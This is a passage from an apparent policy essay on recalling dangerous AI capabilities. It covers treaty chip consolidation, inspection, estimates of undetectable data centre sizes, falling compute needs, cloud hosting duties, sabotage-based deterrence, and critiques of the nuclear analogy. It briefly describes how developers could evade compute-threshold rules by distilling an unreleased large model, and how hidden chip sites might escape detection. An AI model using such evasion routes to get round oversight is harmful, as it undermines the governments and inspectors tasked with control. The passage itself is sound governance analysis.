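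The draft measures computing power in H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site. A hidden group of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one.

Governments would have 120 days to find, list and gather all existing groups of chips above the threshold. They would then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. The owners of smaller groups would move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. In an appendix, governments are expected to find groups of more than 100 chips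 within 100 days, but are allowed two years to find those with between 16 and 100, despite the 120-day deadline.

At the declared sites, inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips, and instruments would record their power use, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the work an owner had declared, to check that the chips had done it. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. To find undeclared chips, governments would use sales records, electricity data, satellite images, interviews, whistleblowers and sting operations.

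This is close to what the WHO did with smallpox virus, but most of the laboratories that gave up the virus had no further use for it. AI chips, by contrast, earn money for their owners every day. Scher and colleagues reply that owners could go on running existing models, and that governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity. But the leading companies would no longer be allowed to train better models, which is a large part of why they buy chips. According to the draft's commentary, the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but leaders are likely to find it if they come to understand the danger.

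Inspectors would also have to establish completeness, as they did in South Africa. Chips allow a balance somewhat like the one for uranium-235:

chips made = chips at declared sites + small groups allowed elsewhere + chips destroyed + chips missing.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even an error of 1 percent in the total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for more than 12,000 groups of 16.

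They also ask how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to miss it. The table combines their answers with MIRI's estimates of how quickly a hidden site could reach the upper training limit.

| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | A very large building and power supply, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | A large cooling plant and 10 megawatts of power use |
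| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Two servers |

Satellites can usually find an undisguised site with 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Such a site could break the draft's limit in little more than a day.

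*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the technical checks best suited to verifying a treaty are speculative or still need research, and that those available now would be of limited use. The draft treaty therefore relies on people inspecting the chips in person.

The best reply to the problem of hidden chips is that governments might have to search for them only once. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden stock could not grow, and it would wear out or become obsolete within years. It would be more like the smallpox material that variolators in China kept in jars, which lost its potency over time, than like a vial of the virus in a freezer.

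The draft forbids anyone to use more than 10^23 operations to further train models that people have already downloaded, but it does not try to withdraw those models, because Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. The commentary also says that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling how people use models as well as how they train them would take more invasive measures. If a dangerous capability has already spread, gathering chips would mainly limit how many copies of a model people can run and how much they can improve it.

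### How quickly the need for chips falls

Chip controls weaken as dangerous tasks require fewer chips. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 77 after one year, 6 after two and one after three.

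But a lower price doesn't always mean fewer chips. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the estimate, measures the cost of having a model answer the questions in five benchmarks. That cost can fall because models need less computing, because chips get cheaper or because competition forces AI companies to accept lower profits. Only the first reduces the computing power a task needs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the 13-fold fall by that figure leaves a little under ninefold, some of which may be due to competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to more efficient algorithms.

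These figures are about running models, whereas the draft treaty limits training. Estimates of the yearly fall in the computing needed for training vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an earlier Epoch AI finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training so far, gives a still higher estimate.

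The estimates differ so much because companies rarely publish how much computing they used, and because few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. The table shows what some of the rates would mean for a task that needs 1,000 H100s today. The last column gives the time until the task could be done with 16 H100s, a group the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in needs | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 16 are enough |
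|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 333 | 111 | 37 | 3.8 years |
| 10-fold | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 years |
| 13-fold | 77 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |

The WHO took about eight years to reduce the number of laboratories holding the virus from 75 to two, and the virus did not become easier to grow during that time. At any of these rates, if a campaign to gather chips took as long, its threshold would end up far too high to control the capability it targeted.

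Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls to a third each year, and warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restriction would also go further than any of the historical reversals, none of which depended on stopping scientists around the world from learning more. Monitoring these researchers will not be enough if AI systems can do the research themselves.

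A limit on large training runs might also slow the fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI describes evidence that some improvements save more computing in large runs than in small ones. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth as much computing as an older design in a very small run, but only a twenty-sixth as much in a run 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few good ideas in bigger and bigger models, and the treaty would stop developers from building bigger ones.

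Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, makes AI capabilities harder to gather back into fewer hands. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities and took about 3 percent as much computation to train. Anyone who can query a strong model may therefore need far fewer chips than its developer did to make a similar one.

### Duties on hosting and cloud companies

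MacCarthy also proposes that governments require model-sharing websites and cloud companies to refuse dangerous models. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are. The draft treaty's commentary suggests that governments could go further and stop countries outside the treaty from renting chips or using models over the internet.

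A website can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned model file by computing the file's digital fingerprint, a short code. But compressing the model or training it slightly further changes the fingerprint, so the website would have to test what altered copies can do. This would be a large and continuing job for a site that holds millions of models.

The closest precedents are the screening of DNA orders and the American law that stopped banks from paying gambling websites. Both rely on companies that customers can't easily do without. AI only partly meets this condition, because people can run smaller models at home. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several general tests. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, cloud companies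 could control access to a new one for about a year before some people could use it without them.

Rules that identify dangerous models by how much computing went into them would also miss some. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on one way round such a rule, in which a developer trains a large model above the limit, never releases it, and distils it into a smaller one below the limit. A government could lower the limit, but Puri warns that a limit low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Testing what models can do avoids that problem but takes the companies much more work.

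MacCarthy responds to such gaps by arguing that the duties only need to keep dangerous models away from most people. That would do little against a skilled group with its own hardware, but even a temporary restriction could give software makers time to repair flaws, and it would not need an agreement between the United States and China.

### Access in exchange for giving up a model

South Africa's virologists gave up their smallpox virus once they had DNA fragments that served the same purpose. Under an equivalent deal for AI, whoever holds a model would delete it in return for supervised use of a strong model kept by its developer. The developer could refuse dangerous requests, keep records and give vetted researchers wider access, much as the WHO planned to let outside scientists work at its approved centres.

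Several proposals contain part of this bargain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate their own most capable AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to states that stayed out. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" would allow advanced AI limited spread, with norms for its use and a system for sharing the benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest pooling resources so that countries don't each need their own programme. These proposals mainly aim to dissuade countries from building strong AI. Using them to reverse proliferation would mean persuading holders to delete models they already had, and taking their word that they had kept no copies.

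South Africa needed the smallpox virus only for diagnosis, but a capable AI model has thousands of uses, some of them secret. A defence ministry or a company with valuable data may not want a foreign supplier to see its requests to the model.

South Africa also kept the fragments, so nobody could take them back. An AI supplier, however, can withdraw access to a model overnight, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so a government that gave up its models would face the same commitment problem as Gaddafi.

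Supporters could reply that a group of suppliers would be more dependable than one, or that a supplier could run the model on chips inside the customer's own country. The draft treaty offers some of the second protection, because large data centres stay where they are and a state that left would still have its chips. But that state could also quickly start training a banned model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place partly because they thought governments were more likely to accept this, which fits Mattiacci and Jones's finding about latency.

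### Sanctions, sabotage and deterrence

The draft treaty provides for increasing pressure on countries that refuse to join, or that join and cheat. Members would first deny them chips and chip-making equipment, then use diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could act to disrupt its work. According to the commentary, a coalition that included both the United States and China should be strong enough to bring in or hold back all other countries.

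Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang centred their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, on disruption. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Hatz explains that they adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence would expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack data centres or their power supplies. The three argue that the great powers can already do this to one another, so the threat doesn't depend on a treaty.

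The strategy also has a non-proliferation part, which would keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Neither part offers much help once such people have a model. Sanctions require an identifiable target with something to lose, and no government knows who most holders of open models are. An attack on a data centre can stop a model in training, but it does not affect copies of a finished model elsewhere.

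Libya is the closest historical case, because the pressure on it combined sanctions, threats and the seizure of a shipment. That pressure worked partly because Libya had bought almost everything abroad and could not have replaced it. A country that needs many thousands of advanced chips is in a similar position today, but someone with a downloaded model and a few graphics cards is not. Threats also worked badly in Libya until Gaddafi believed that giving in would end them. States that threaten each other's data centres would need a way to give the same assurance.

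Deterrence by sabotage would require a government to judge from outside whether a rival was about to build superintelligence or just training its next commercial model, and a mistake could start a war. As training needs fall, the projects will also become smaller and harder to find. Hatz cites a proposal by Baum and colleagues for states to deter attacks on their AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate. If those threats were believable, they would weaken the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on.

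Defenders of the strategy can argue that deterrence only has to prevent the most dangerous projects, which for now need data centres too large to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. This argument is a good reason to take the strategy seriously as a way to stop new capabilities from appearing, but not as a way to reverse their spread.

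### Defence where recall fails

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, assumes that dangerous technology will spread. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he urged people to speed up the development of technologies that favour defence over attack, an approach he calls "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. His examples include vaccines, air filtration, early detection of outbreaks, more secure software and better tools for judging whether information is true. None of these gives a central authority control over the dangerous technology.

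Two precedents are the smallpox research that produced new vaccines and drugs in case somebody had kept the virus, and the Windows patch that protected updated computers from EternalBlue. In both cases the defenders knew what they were defending against, but an AI model might help someone make a weapon that nobody has prepared for.

Scher and colleagues make this objection. They expect some AI-assisted weapons, perhaps biological ones, to be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually has the advantage, as it may in computer security, attackers could do great damage before defenders repaired every important system.

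Buterin has partly accepted the point about time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he wrote that if legal liability for AI developers proved too weak, he would favour a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, so that people could prepare. Large AI machines would contain a component that stopped them from running unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. Three of the eight plans in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a similar chip-licensing system. Such a pause would slow the development of stronger models while defenders caught up, but people could still run small models at home.

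### Power for those who keep the capability

Consolidation always leaves somebody holding the capability. This matters more for AI than for smallpox, because the American and Russian governments gain little from a few hundred frozen vials. Whoever keeps the strongest AI can use it every day to gain wealth, intelligence and military power. A plan that made accidents and misuse less likely could therefore also let a few governments or companies dominate everyone else.

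This could happen between countries under the draft treaty. Its Executive Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries would accept inspections and limits on research without a vote. Hatz reports a warning from Emery-Xu and colleagues that plans led by a "club" of advanced states risk creating or deepening global inequality, as critics have long said of the nuclear regime.

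Rivals may also see such a plan as an attempt to keep them behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the NPT, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will make a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

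Within a country, officials who track chips and interview researchers could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that the present course is worse. They say that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The treaty would prevent this by stopping everyone, including the states on the Council, from building one. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and carry out extensive surveillance. They argue that international oversight, narrow legal powers and openness would limit abuse.

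Their reply is strongest for a treaty that binds the keepers as much as everyone else. It would not justify a plan in which others gave up their models while a few American or Chinese companies kept building stronger ones. The reply also depends on superintelligence being possible and close. People who expect AI to develop more slowly have less reason to accept new government powers now to prevent a concentration of power later.

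Sharing the benefits, as Chips for Peace and NPT+ propose, would answer part of the objection. Countries without strong models of their own could still have better medicine or cheaper software. But they would have no control over the technology, and the countries that controlled it could threaten to stop sharing.

### How critics judge the nuclear analogy

Many of these plans borrow from nuclear arms control. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sets out the main criticisms of doing so:

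- Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy.
- Software is harder to detect than nuclear material.
- Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.
- AI changes faster than institutions can respond.
- Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and nothing like the bombing of Hiroshima has settled the question.

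Critics make these points most often about an "IAEA for AI". They add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh.

The comparison between chips and uranium avoids some of these problems, since both are physical and come from few suppliers. But Sastry and colleagues, who did much to develop the idea of governing AI through computing power, acknowledge that chips give off no radiation for a detector to pick up and that nuclear technology has no close equivalent to releasing a model's weights. Baker, who studied the record of nuclear verification, is more hopeful. He argues that checking AI hardware could become no harder than the work arms inspectors have managed before, provided that governments develop the methods early.

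Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. Many of the 43 works use nuclear history to describe rivalry more precisely, to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, or to show that governments have seriously considered ideas as radical as international ownership of a technology. They do not claim that a nuclear policy would suit AI, and differences between the two fields can be informative for these purposes. This is a fair reason to study the history, but it does not show that any particular proposal would work for chips and software.

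Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that AI, like nuclear technology, could cause irreversible harm, but argues that AI spreads so much faster that treaties may be too slow to govern it. The draft treaty tries to deal with this by letting the head of its technical body change the limits on training and chips immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.
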